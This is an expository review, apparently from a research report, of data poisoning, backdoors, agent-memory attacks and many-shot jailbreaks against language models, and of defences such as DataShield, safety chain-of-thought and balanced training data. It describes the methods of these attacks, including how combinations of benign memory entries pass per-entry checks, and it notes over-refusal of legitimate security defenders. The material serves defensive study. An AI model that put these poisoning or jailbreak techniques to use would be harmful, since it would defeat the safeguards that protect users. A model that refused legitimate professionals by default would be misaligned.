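### Agent memory

Some agents write their own examples. After a task, the agent saves a short lesson, such as a rule or a reusable skill, and loads relevant lessons in later sessions. Early attacks on these memories assumed that the attacker could write to them directly. In newer attacks, the attacker only gives the agent tasks, and the agent writes the entries itself.

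Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, tested whether saved lessons that are each harmless can together weaken an agent's refusals. An automated attacker gave the agent a series of harmless tasks and could read, but not edit, the lessons the agent saved from them. The attacker then made a harmful request in a fresh session, where the agent still had those lessons but not the earlier conversations.

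On average, the attack succeeded on 82% of requests to agents built on GPT-5 mini and 90% of requests to agents built on Llama 3.1 8B. An older attack that inserts malicious records directly into the memory succeeded on 52% and 70%.

The attacker also reworded its final request, but the rewording doesn't fully explain the result. In tests of Llama on JailbreakBench, the reworded request succeeded 29% of the time without the planted lessons and 89% with them. Success remained limited when the researchers kept only a small part of the planted set, and it rose fastest as the set neared completion. This is good evidence that the lessons worked together.

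It matters that the attacker could read the saved lessons, because not every product allows this. The same person planted the lessons and made the harmful request, so the experiment shows how people could weaken their own agent. Other users would be at risk if they shared the agent's memory, as coworkers might so that it learns from all of them, but Yan and colleagues did not test that case.

### Why checking entries one at a time fails

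Checking each entry separately can establish only that each one is safe alone. Suppose an agent complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, and each of five entries triples the odds of compliance (these numbers are invented). Any one entry raises the rate to 2.9%, so a check that rejects an entry only if it pushes the rate above 5% would accept all five. Together, the five entries multiply the odds by 243 and raise the rate to 71%.

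Entries can also supply different parts of an answer, where each part is ordinary on its own. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited the same weakness when they split an attack into routine tasks.

Checking every combination of entries is impractical, since a memory of 100 entries contains about 75 million sets of five. An operator could instead check only the entries that the agent loads for a request, together with that request. Yan and colleagues recommend assessing the cumulative effect of a memory but did not test a defence that does so.

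The planted entries last until someone deletes them or the agent replaces them. In the experiments, the attack weakened only gradually as researchers gave the agent more unrelated experience beforehand. Deleting even some of the planted entries should help, because the attack needed most of them.

A person reading through the memory would probably notice nothing wrong. Changes in the agent's behaviour are easier to detect, and Yan and colleagues define the damage in a way that an operator could measure:

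damage = harmful compliance with the current memory − harmful compliance with the original memory

An operator could regularly send both versions of the agent the same harmful requests and compare the answers. This would also detect unintended damage. Earlier work that the researchers cite found that ordinary experience can weaken an agent's refusals.

### Pretraining data

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where almost anyone can add something. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment added to a web page would end up in a training set:

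P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates suggests that an attempt to plant a comment on a given page would reach the training set about 0.13% of the time. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The true number is probably higher, because some comment sections may not accept posts from strangers.

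The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

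The planted behaviour was a backdoor: the model was meant to produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 260 million tokens, whereas 250 documents contain about 420,000.

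Souly and colleagues did not test compliance with harmful requests at this stage because a newly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse, so it may answer them whether or not anyone has poisoned it. In their other pretraining experiment, they used poisoned examples to make the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

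The number may differ for other behaviours or much larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which also used gibberish and a change of language, found that sensitivity to poisoning varies with model size and how far training has progressed.

### Fine-tuning data

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that ordinary web users usually cannot reach the later stages of training. But many organisations collect instruction data through crowdsourcing or from open-source contributors, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they have difficulty vetting this data. A dishonest contractor could also add poisoned examples.

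Souly and colleagues tested harmful compliance by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests with a trigger paired with harmful answers, an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger paired with refusals, and harmless examples. With 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, one model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor.

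They also fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the total number of examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 · *n*⁻ᶜ, where *c* = 0.86ᵇ

The table shows the rates that the formula gives.

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Doubling the poisoned examples from 10 to 20 has a far larger effect than making the whole set 100 times bigger. The formula is only a rough summary, since its maximum is 86% and one model reached 96%. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas might fit equally well.

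An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change may need even fewer examples. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on sets of 5,000 examples. They report that as few as ten harmful examples (0.2% of the data) could remove refusals almost entirely, although the effect depended on the training settings. They also found that customers of commercial fine-tuning services could remove a model's safeguards, in several cases despite the provider's checks on training data.

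### How long the training effect lasts

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, so its effect carries over into later conversations, but further training can weaken it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor had almost disappeared after another 100,000 clean examples.

They also imitated safety training by taking models with the backdoor that makes them switch to German and teaching them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training almost removed it from a smaller open model. The test favoured the defence, because the new training directly discouraged answers in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot target the training so precisely.

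Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in language models. Ordinary instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors that researchers had fine-tuned into Claude models survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

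Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on the behaviour it plants. In another study that Souly and colleagues cite, backdoors that produce gibberish survived, but those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. The result for 250 documents therefore does not establish that a stranger on the web could make a finished assistant comply with harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack of this kind.

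### Ranking risky examples with DataShield

Developers can try to remove dangerous examples before training, but this is difficult because even harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ranks fine-tuning examples by how closely a language model's internal representations of them resemble those of compliance with harmful requests.

They take three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral and find the three layers in each that most affect refusals. They then run 100 harmful requests through each model, once with a refusal attached and once with a harmful answer. They use the activity in those layers to calculate the 16 directions that best describe the refusals (the safe subspace) and the 16 that best describe the harmful answers (the unsafe subspace).

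For each fine-tuning example, DataShield measures how much of the activity *h* lies in a subspace *U*:

*φ*(*h*, *U*) = (length of the part of *h* in *U*)² / (length of *h*)²

If *h* has length 5 and its part in the unsafe subspace has length 3, *φ* is 3²/5², or 0.36. The risk score is *φ* for the unsafe subspace minus *φ* for the safe one, averaged over the three models. If *φ* were 0.36 for the unsafe subspace and 0.32 for the safe one in all three models, the score would be 0.04.

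DataShield then removes the highest-scoring fifth of the examples. Another version scores short segments of each answer. It leaves the riskiest fifth of the segments in the text but stops the model from learning to write them.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four other models on two public instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly. They measured attack success on HarmBench and on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests for testing models after fine-tuning. The table gives averages calculated from their published results.

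| Training data | HEx-PHI | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| Without a random fifth | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Filtered by SOT, the best rival method | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Without DataShield's riskiest fifth | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| With DataShield's riskiest segments masked | 10.2% | 19.5% |

The models remained almost as good at following ordinary instructions. Scoring about 14,000 examples took 64 minutes for the version that removes whole examples.

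DataShield's improvement is large, but the abstract overstates its lead over rival methods. The abstract reports reductions of 14.6% for removing examples and 32.3% for masking segments, but the averages in the paper are 8.6 and 28.9 percentage points. Much of the lead in masking comes from testing the rival method, TOSS, on models it had not been set up for. When TOSS could use the model being fine-tuned, DataShield's lead on Dolly fell from about 29 points to about 10.

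The examples that DataShield rates as risky are surprisingly ordinary, such as a list of signs that a partner is cheating and a list of physical features that someone might want to change. One low-risk example is an answer in which the assistant says it is a computer model and doesn't dream. DataShield may therefore be partly detecting whether an answer sounds like a cautious assistant, regardless of its subject. That could still be useful, since training on many answers without that caution might make a model less cautious.

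### What each screening method misses

Wu and colleagues did not compare DataShield with a keyword filter or a judge model, so no common test shows which of the three works best. But the methods examine different things, which suggests where each would fail.

| Method | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Known harmful terms and trigger phrases | Harmful meaning in ordinary words, and unknown triggers |
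| Judge model | Requests and answers with a recognisably harmful meaning | Examples that look harmless but weaken refusals |
| DataShield | Examples that resemble compliance inside a model | Planted behaviour unrelated to refusal, such as gibberish or a preference for a company |

A keyword filter needs the least computing and is easy to audit, but it would also flag legitimate security questions and the attacks that developers include in safety training. A judge model can consider the answer as well, so it could keep a harmful request followed by a refusal and reject the same request followed by instructions. It would probably catch the openly harmful poisoned answers in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. But *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) warns that harmless-looking samples can pass a content inspection and still undermine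 safety.

DataShield is designed to address that gap, but Wu and colleagues tested it on ordinary data, not on examples planted by an attacker. It also removes a fifth of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned. From a million examples containing 250 poisoned ones, it would discard 200,000. Like the other two methods, it scores each example separately, so it could miss examples that are dangerous only in combination, as those in an agent's memory can be.

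An imperfect filter can still stop an attack that needs a minimum number of examples. A filter that removed 90% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 25, well below the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 2,500 documents, or look for a kind of example that it always accepts.

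## What should safety training data contain?

After removing poisoned examples from a training set, a developer must still decide what to include. Researchers disagree about how much training can protect a model against attacks that use harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needs but left the slope of the power law unchanged. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning flattened the slope.

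### Height and slope

On the invented curve with *C* = 10, *α* = 0.5 and no floor, 64 demonstrations lower the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer to 1.25. The table shows how many demonstrations the attacker needs to reach 1.25 after training that changes only *C* or only *α*.

| Effect of training | Curve | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 · *n*^(−0.5) | 64 |
| Doubles *C* | 20 · *n*^(−0.5) | 256 |
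| Halves *α* | 10 · *n*^(−0.25) | 4,096 |

Doubling *C* quadruples the number, and halving *α* squares it. The demonstrations in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0 averaged about 340 tokens, so 256 would take up about 87,000 tokens and 4,096 about 1.4 million. Many models now accept the shorter prompt, but the longer one would not fit in a million-token context window.

A change in height is also easier to undo. Anil and colleagues warn that an attacker can lower *C* again by adding another jailbreak to the demonstrations. If that jailbreak halved *C*, the number of demonstrations needed would fall from the table's 256 back to 64. With the flatter curve, it would fall from 4,096 to 256, so that curve is vulnerable too. Extra demonstrations would be useless only if the curve were completely flat.

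### Training that changed only the height

Anil and colleagues first tracked models during ordinary supervised and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the models became less likely to give harmful answers when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations raised that likelihood as steeply as before.

They then trained the model on examples of the attack. Each supervised example contained one to ten demonstrations. The examples covered every combination of harmless and harmful questions, answers and final requests, and all ended in an acceptable answer, so the demonstrations carried no information about whether the model should behave well. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, this training had moved the curve up but left its exponent largely the same.

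Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave a similar result. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual harmful prompts with attacks containing up to ten demonstrations, and a preference model penalised harmful answers. Increasing the share of attacks, up to half of the training prompts, made no qualitative difference. The floor, *K*, also changed little. They concluded that more of the same training would not protect a model at every prompt length, but left open whether a different kind of training might.

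### Longer attacks that end in a refusal

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned one model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, on about 4,000 examples. Some of the attack examples contained 8 to 49 harmful questions with answers, then another harmful question and a refusal. Others contained 8 to 65 ordinary questions with insulting answers, and ended with a civil answer. They made 24 attacks of each length, so if they used every length in both ranges, about 2,400 of the examples were attacks.

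Half of the attacks used Llama's real role markers. The other half put the whole dialogue inside a single user message, with imitation markers chosen at random from a plausible set. Some of these prompts changed markers partway through.

The rest of the dataset was everyday and scientific conversations, plus a small set of number-sequence tasks that the model could solve only by working out a pattern from examples. The researchers calculated the loss (the error that training reduces) on only the final reply in the attack examples, but on all the assistant's replies in ordinary conversations.

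They then attacked the model with 48 demonstrations, or 28 for one set of requests. The table shows how often the judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified the answer as inappropriate.

| Requests | Real markers, before training | Real markers, after | Imitation markers, before training | Imitation markers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from a source used in training | 44% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
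| Harmful, second source | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, third source | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless, with insults as demonstrations | 96% | 0% | 73% | 1% |

The second and third sources did not appear in the training data, so the protection carried over to new requests. It also carried over to attacks shorter than any in training. With four demonstrations under real markers, the share of inappropriate answers in the insult test fell from 42% to 2%.

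To find the slopes, Ackerman and Panickssery plotted the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Their published values are consistent with a slope measured per doubling of the number of demonstrations, so they are not values of *α*. A negative slope means that more demonstrations make a harmful answer more likely.

| Requests | Imitation markers, before training | Real markers, after | Imitation markers, after |
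|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from a source used in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful, second source | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful, third source | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Before training, attacks with real markers had a slope of −0.013 on insults. On all three sets of harmful requests, their slopes were significantly steeper than those of attacks with imitation markers. After training, the curves for three of the four sets were flat or rising.

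The exception is the set whose source had also supplied training examples. This is odd, since one would expect training to work best there. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that the trained model would start giving harmful answers to these requests at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. So for this set, the training increased the number of demonstrations the attack needs but did not rule the attack out.

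Ackerman and Panickssery could have tested that prediction. They stopped at 48 demonstrations because, they say, Llama 3.1's context window is 8,192 tokens. Meta designed the model for about 128,000, and Kim and colleagues filled a window of that size in their own attacks on Llama models. Stopping at 48 is a serious limitation because harmful answers from Claude 2.0 became common only between 32 and 64 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery argue that their curves should stay straight because Anil's team saw no change of slope into the hundreds of demonstrations, but Anil's team tested models without this training.

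### Effects on ordinary answers

After training, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that look toxic, so it had not learned to resist attacks by refusing too much. It refused the toxic prompts at least as often as before, and it was just as good at working out the unexplained odd-and-even rule. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, its average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

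In side-by-side comparisons of long conversations, the judge models preferred the trained model's refusals, which were more specific to the request. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies to conversations from Chatbot Arena, it preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. It may have learned this style from the conversations in its training set, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set would reduce the problem.

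### Removing role markers

A provider can delete real role markers from user input, so an attacker has to use imitations. On the Llama model before the extra training, this alone reduced the rate of inappropriate answers to harmful requests from 21–44% to 1% or less. It was much less effective against insults, where 73% of answers were still inappropriate.

Anil's team reported that altered markers left the slope unchanged, and Ackerman and Panickssery present their result as contradicting this. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Anil's team tested altered markers on insults, where the Llama slope was −0.013 with either kind of marker. The two groups' results do differ in the height of the curve, since altered markers seemed to make the attack on Claude 2.0 more effective.

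Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted partly because it could not make sense of unfamiliar markers. If so, removing the real markers from typed text would protect a more capable model less, because it might work out what substitutes meant. The experiment in which a model learned within a few exchanges which fruit name stood for which speaker suggests this. Removing markers also does not stop someone whose API access lets them write earlier assistant replies directly.

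A different approach marks authorship inside the model. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs* describes adding a small set of "coloring" vectors to the model's internal activity and training the model to interpret them as a sign of who wrote each piece of text. An attacker who can only send text cannot forge these vectors. But Ackerman and Panickssery tried five types of vector at many layers and strengths and could not reliably beat fine-tuning alone. When they added vectors without training, the change was either too small to stop the attack or large enough to also disrupt harmless in-context learning.

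### Why did only one slope flatten?

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the length of the attacks. Anil's team trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested over nearly the same range. Anil and colleagues describe one slope for the whole range, which suggests that their models didn't learn to resist only attacks about as long as those they were trained on. If they had, the curve should have flattened up to ten demonstrations and become steeper afterwards.

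Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers, and write that without them the trained model does not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because a model can learn to recognise the format if every attack in training shares it, but if the markers keep changing, the model has to learn that earlier replies don't oblige it to continue in the same way. However, their main results include no model trained without imitation markers, so readers cannot tell how much the markers contributed. It is also unclear why training without varied formats would leave the slope unchanged when the test attacks look like the training attacks.

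Anil and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor, *K*, while Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, which assumes that the floor is zero. On the invented curve, the negative log-likelihood falls from 10 to 1.25 between one demonstration and 64, a factor of eight. With a floor of 1, it would fall from 11 to 2.25, a factor of 4.9, and a straight line through those two points would give an exponent of about 0.38 instead of 0.5. Part of the flattening could therefore come from a raised floor. A raised floor and a smaller exponent would both hinder an attacker, but they lead to different predictions for very long prompts.

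Finally, the experiments used different models. Larger Claude models generally learned faster from demonstrations, so a method that works on a model with 8 billion weights may be too weak for a leading model. The combination of longer attacks and varied formats seems the most likely explanation, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it.

### Training a model to assess the request first

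None of this training concerned authority framing. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covered authority framing along with many other jailbreaks. Its method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, teaches a model to write a short assessment of each request before answering.

The training data started with 4,994 harmful requests on 48 topics. GPT-4o mini rewrote these in slang and unusual dialects, or added context such as role-play, an expert's endorsement or a logical argument. Each answer to a harmful request summarises what the user wants, states whether and why the request falls into any of eight categories of harm, and declines. For harmless requests, taken from the public Dolly collection, the answer gives the same kind of assessment, followed by the original model's reply. Using the model's own replies might also avoid the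 change of style that Ackerman and Panickssery saw.

Yang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested 26 attacks on them. They also trained versions without the rewritten requests and versions without the assessment. The table gives attack success rates for two kinds of authority framing and, for comparison, for requests translated into Malayalam.

| Model and attack | Original | Rewritten requests only | Assessment only | Both |
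|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, expert endorsement | 13% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Mistral, authority endorsement | 15% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Mistral, Malayalam | 55% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama, expert endorsement | 9% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, authority endorsement | 14% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama, Malayalam | 38% | 25% | 11% | 3% |

Training on varied requests with plain refusals worked about as well against authority framing as the full method did. Assessing the request helped far more when requests were translated and the model had to work out what an unfamiliar text meant. Training may not be necessary for every model. A conversationally worded instruction in the prompt to assess the request cut Llama's rates to 1% for expert endorsement and 0% for authority endorsement, while Mistral's rates with the same instruction were 8% and 12%.

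The test behind these authority results was favourable because SORRY-Bench supplied both the sample jailbreaks that GPT-4o mini used as examples for its rewriting and the jailbreaks used to test the result. Yang and colleagues give no rates for the same SORRY-Bench requests without an endorsement, so the table doesn't show how much the endorsement contributed. None of the 26 attacks uses harmful demonstrations.

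The method takes some extra time because the model writes an assessment even for harmless requests. It may also make the model somewhat less capable. Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 2.5 percentage points in one of the paper's tables and by 7 in another. OpenAI has used a related method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models, but Yang and colleagues cite later studies in which jailbreaks still worked on advanced reasoning models.

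### Rules for choosing examples

The experiments suggest several rules for putting together safety training data. In the table, "tested alone" means researchers compared models trained with and without a feature, and "tested in a mix" means they tested it only along with other features.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Include harmless requests with full answers | Tested alone |
| Vary the wording and context of harmful requests | Tested alone |
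| Include long attacks that end in a proper refusal | Tested in a mix, up to 48 demonstrations |
| Use both real and imitation role markers | Tested in a mix |
| Include harmless tasks that require learning from examples | Tested in a mix |
| Pair each request with and without a credential claim | Inferred |
| Include genuine defenders' requests | Inferred |
| Keep whole families of attack out of training, for testing | Inferred from how other defences failed |
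| Keep benchmark items out | Inferred |
| Exclude harmful text from the loss | Inferred, as a precaution |

The evidence is clearest for including harmless requests. When Yang and colleagues left these out of the training data, both models learned to refuse everything and so scored zero on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Their attack success rates were also zero on nearly every attack, so anyone who looked only at those rates would have judged them the safest models.

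If a model accepts a million tokens, it is impractical for its developer to include many attacks of the maximum length. The developer could use a series of lengths, each twice as long as the last, since a power law falls by the same proportion with every doubling. Nine lengths would cover the range from 8 to 2,048 demonstrations.

Safety training data should include harmless tasks so that the model still learns from examples it should follow. Anil and colleagues warn that if the same internal mechanisms let a model learn from both harmful and harmless examples, suppressing one kind of learning could damage the other. An easy test could use strings of ones and zeros. A harder test would be a moderator's prompt with fifty abusive comments and their correct labels, where the content is unpleasant but the pattern is legitimate. A developer could train on some of these tasks and test on others.

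### Pairs that differ only in the claim

The training set that Yang and colleagues built could teach a model to distrust honest professionals. GPT-4o mini added expert endorsements only to the harmful requests. Every added endorsement therefore preceded a refusal, and a model could reduce its errors by learning to distrust any mention of an expert. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge would not detect this. Something similar may explain why, in the study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused student defenders more often when the students mentioned their authorisation.

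Paired examples would remove the association. The developer writes each request twice, once with a credential claim and once without, and gives both the same answer. Across the whole set, the chance that the right answer is a refusal is then the same with the claim as without it:

P(refusal | claim) = P(refusal | no claim)

A third version can show the model a case where someone has checked the claim of authority. The table gives an example of how the answers might vary for security work.

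| Request | No claim | User's own claim | Provider's verified record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a suspicious log entry | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Write code that demonstrates a published vulnerability | Decline and offer defensive help | Decline and offer the same help | Answer |
| Break into a company's system without its consent | Decline | Decline | Decline |

A model trained this way would learn that a verified record can change the answer but a user's own claim usually cannot. Some pairs should include a stated intention to cause harm in one prompt, and a refusal only for that prompt, so that the model does not learn to ignore everything users say about themselves. To check the result, the developer could use new pairs to compare refusal rates with and without a claim of authority. The difference should be close to zero for both harmless and harmful requests.

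Nobody has shown that balancing the training data would work for credential claims. The dataset that Anil and colleagues used against demonstrations was balanced in much the same way, with acceptable answers following both harmful and harmless demonstrations, but adding more demonstrations still affected the trained models. A single sentence about the user's job is much weaker evidence than a long run of replies, so balancing may work better for credential claims.

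Requests in invented pairs may also sound unlike those of real professionals, which is the main reason to include requests that defenders have sent. Campbell and colleagues recommend learning from cases where a model refused too much. The refused requests they studied were close in meaning, so a modest number of corrected examples might fix many refusals. A developer would first have to remove details of weaknesses in the defenders' organisations. People would also have to review complaints about refusals, because attackers would complain too.

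### Attacks kept back for testing

Training against one kind of attack protects a model unevenly against others. Yang and colleagues compared their model with two earlier defences for Mistral 7B. R2D2 trains a model on strings that an algorithm has optimised to cause harmful answers. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activity associated with harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates. In the first two rows, the rates for the original model and the earlier defences come from previous research.

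| Attack | Original | R2D2 | Circuit breakers | Safety Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | 89% | 8% | 11% | 38% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 70% | 60% | 23% | 0% |
| Role-play | 72% | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| Authority endorsement | 15% | 15% | 7% | 1% |

R2D2 almost stopped the optimised strings it had trained against but did little against the other three attacks in the table. It did block some other attacks that it had not trained on. For example, the success rate of an attack that dictates how the answer should begin fell from 92% to 16%. Circuit breakers made Llama more vulnerable to misrepresentation, a persuasion technique that relies on a false account of the requester or the situation. Its success rate rose from 5% to 35%.

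A developer who holds back a random tenth of the examples for testing would miss failures on new kinds of attack, because the same kinds would be in both parts. It is better to hold back a whole family of attacks, such as every prompt in which an official endorses the request, and test on it after training on the others. The developer can repeat this with each family in turn to see which kinds of protection transfer, and train the final model on all but one or two families.

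Benchmark items need the same separation. Developers need to remove near matches as well as exact copies from training, since a model trained on a reworded AdvBench request has still been exposed to the test. They can find near matches by comparing the meaning of requests. The jailbreak templates and sample prompts used to generate training data need the same check, as the overlap with SORRY-Bench shows.

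### Harmful text that the model reads but does not practise

Examples of failed attacks contain a great deal of harmful text. To let a model read this text without learning to write it, developers mask the loss:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ · log P(token *t* | earlier tokens)

The mask *m*ₜ is 1 for tokens in the final refusal and 0 for everything before it. Suppose a refusal of 40 tokens follows 8,000 tokens of harmful demonstrations. Without the mask, about 99.5% of the tokens the model is trained to predict would come from the attack.

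Masking harmful replies is a precaution, and the only direct comparison does not favour it on the measured results. In an appendix, Ackerman and Panickssery report also calculating the loss on some of the harmful replies inside imitation dialogues, hoping the model would distinguish more sharply between a fake assistant and the real one. This was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, and the model's answers and other abilities looked good. They abandoned the method because the model might have been learning bad behaviour that their tests did not reveal. That was a sensible choice, given how few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals. DataShield's results for masked segments also give masking some indirect support.

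### Adding newly discovered attacks

Any fixed dataset goes out of date. With a system such as Safety Context Retrieval, the developer can first respond quickly to a new attack by adding examples of it to the system's store, without retraining the model. The developer could later move those examples into the training set, together with harmless requests in the same form so that the model doesn't learn to refuse requests just because of their form. The developer should keep some variants of the attack out of the training set for testing.

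Attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests are harder to turn into training examples. Yang and colleagues suggest adding them to the training data, but if the developer labelled each request as harmful, the model would learn to refuse routine work such as checking whether a password is valid. The training example would have to be the whole conversation, in which the model helps at first and refuses only once the purpose is clear. The developer has no such conversation to train on when an attacker sends each request in a separate session, as the 2025 espionage group did with its many copies of Claude.
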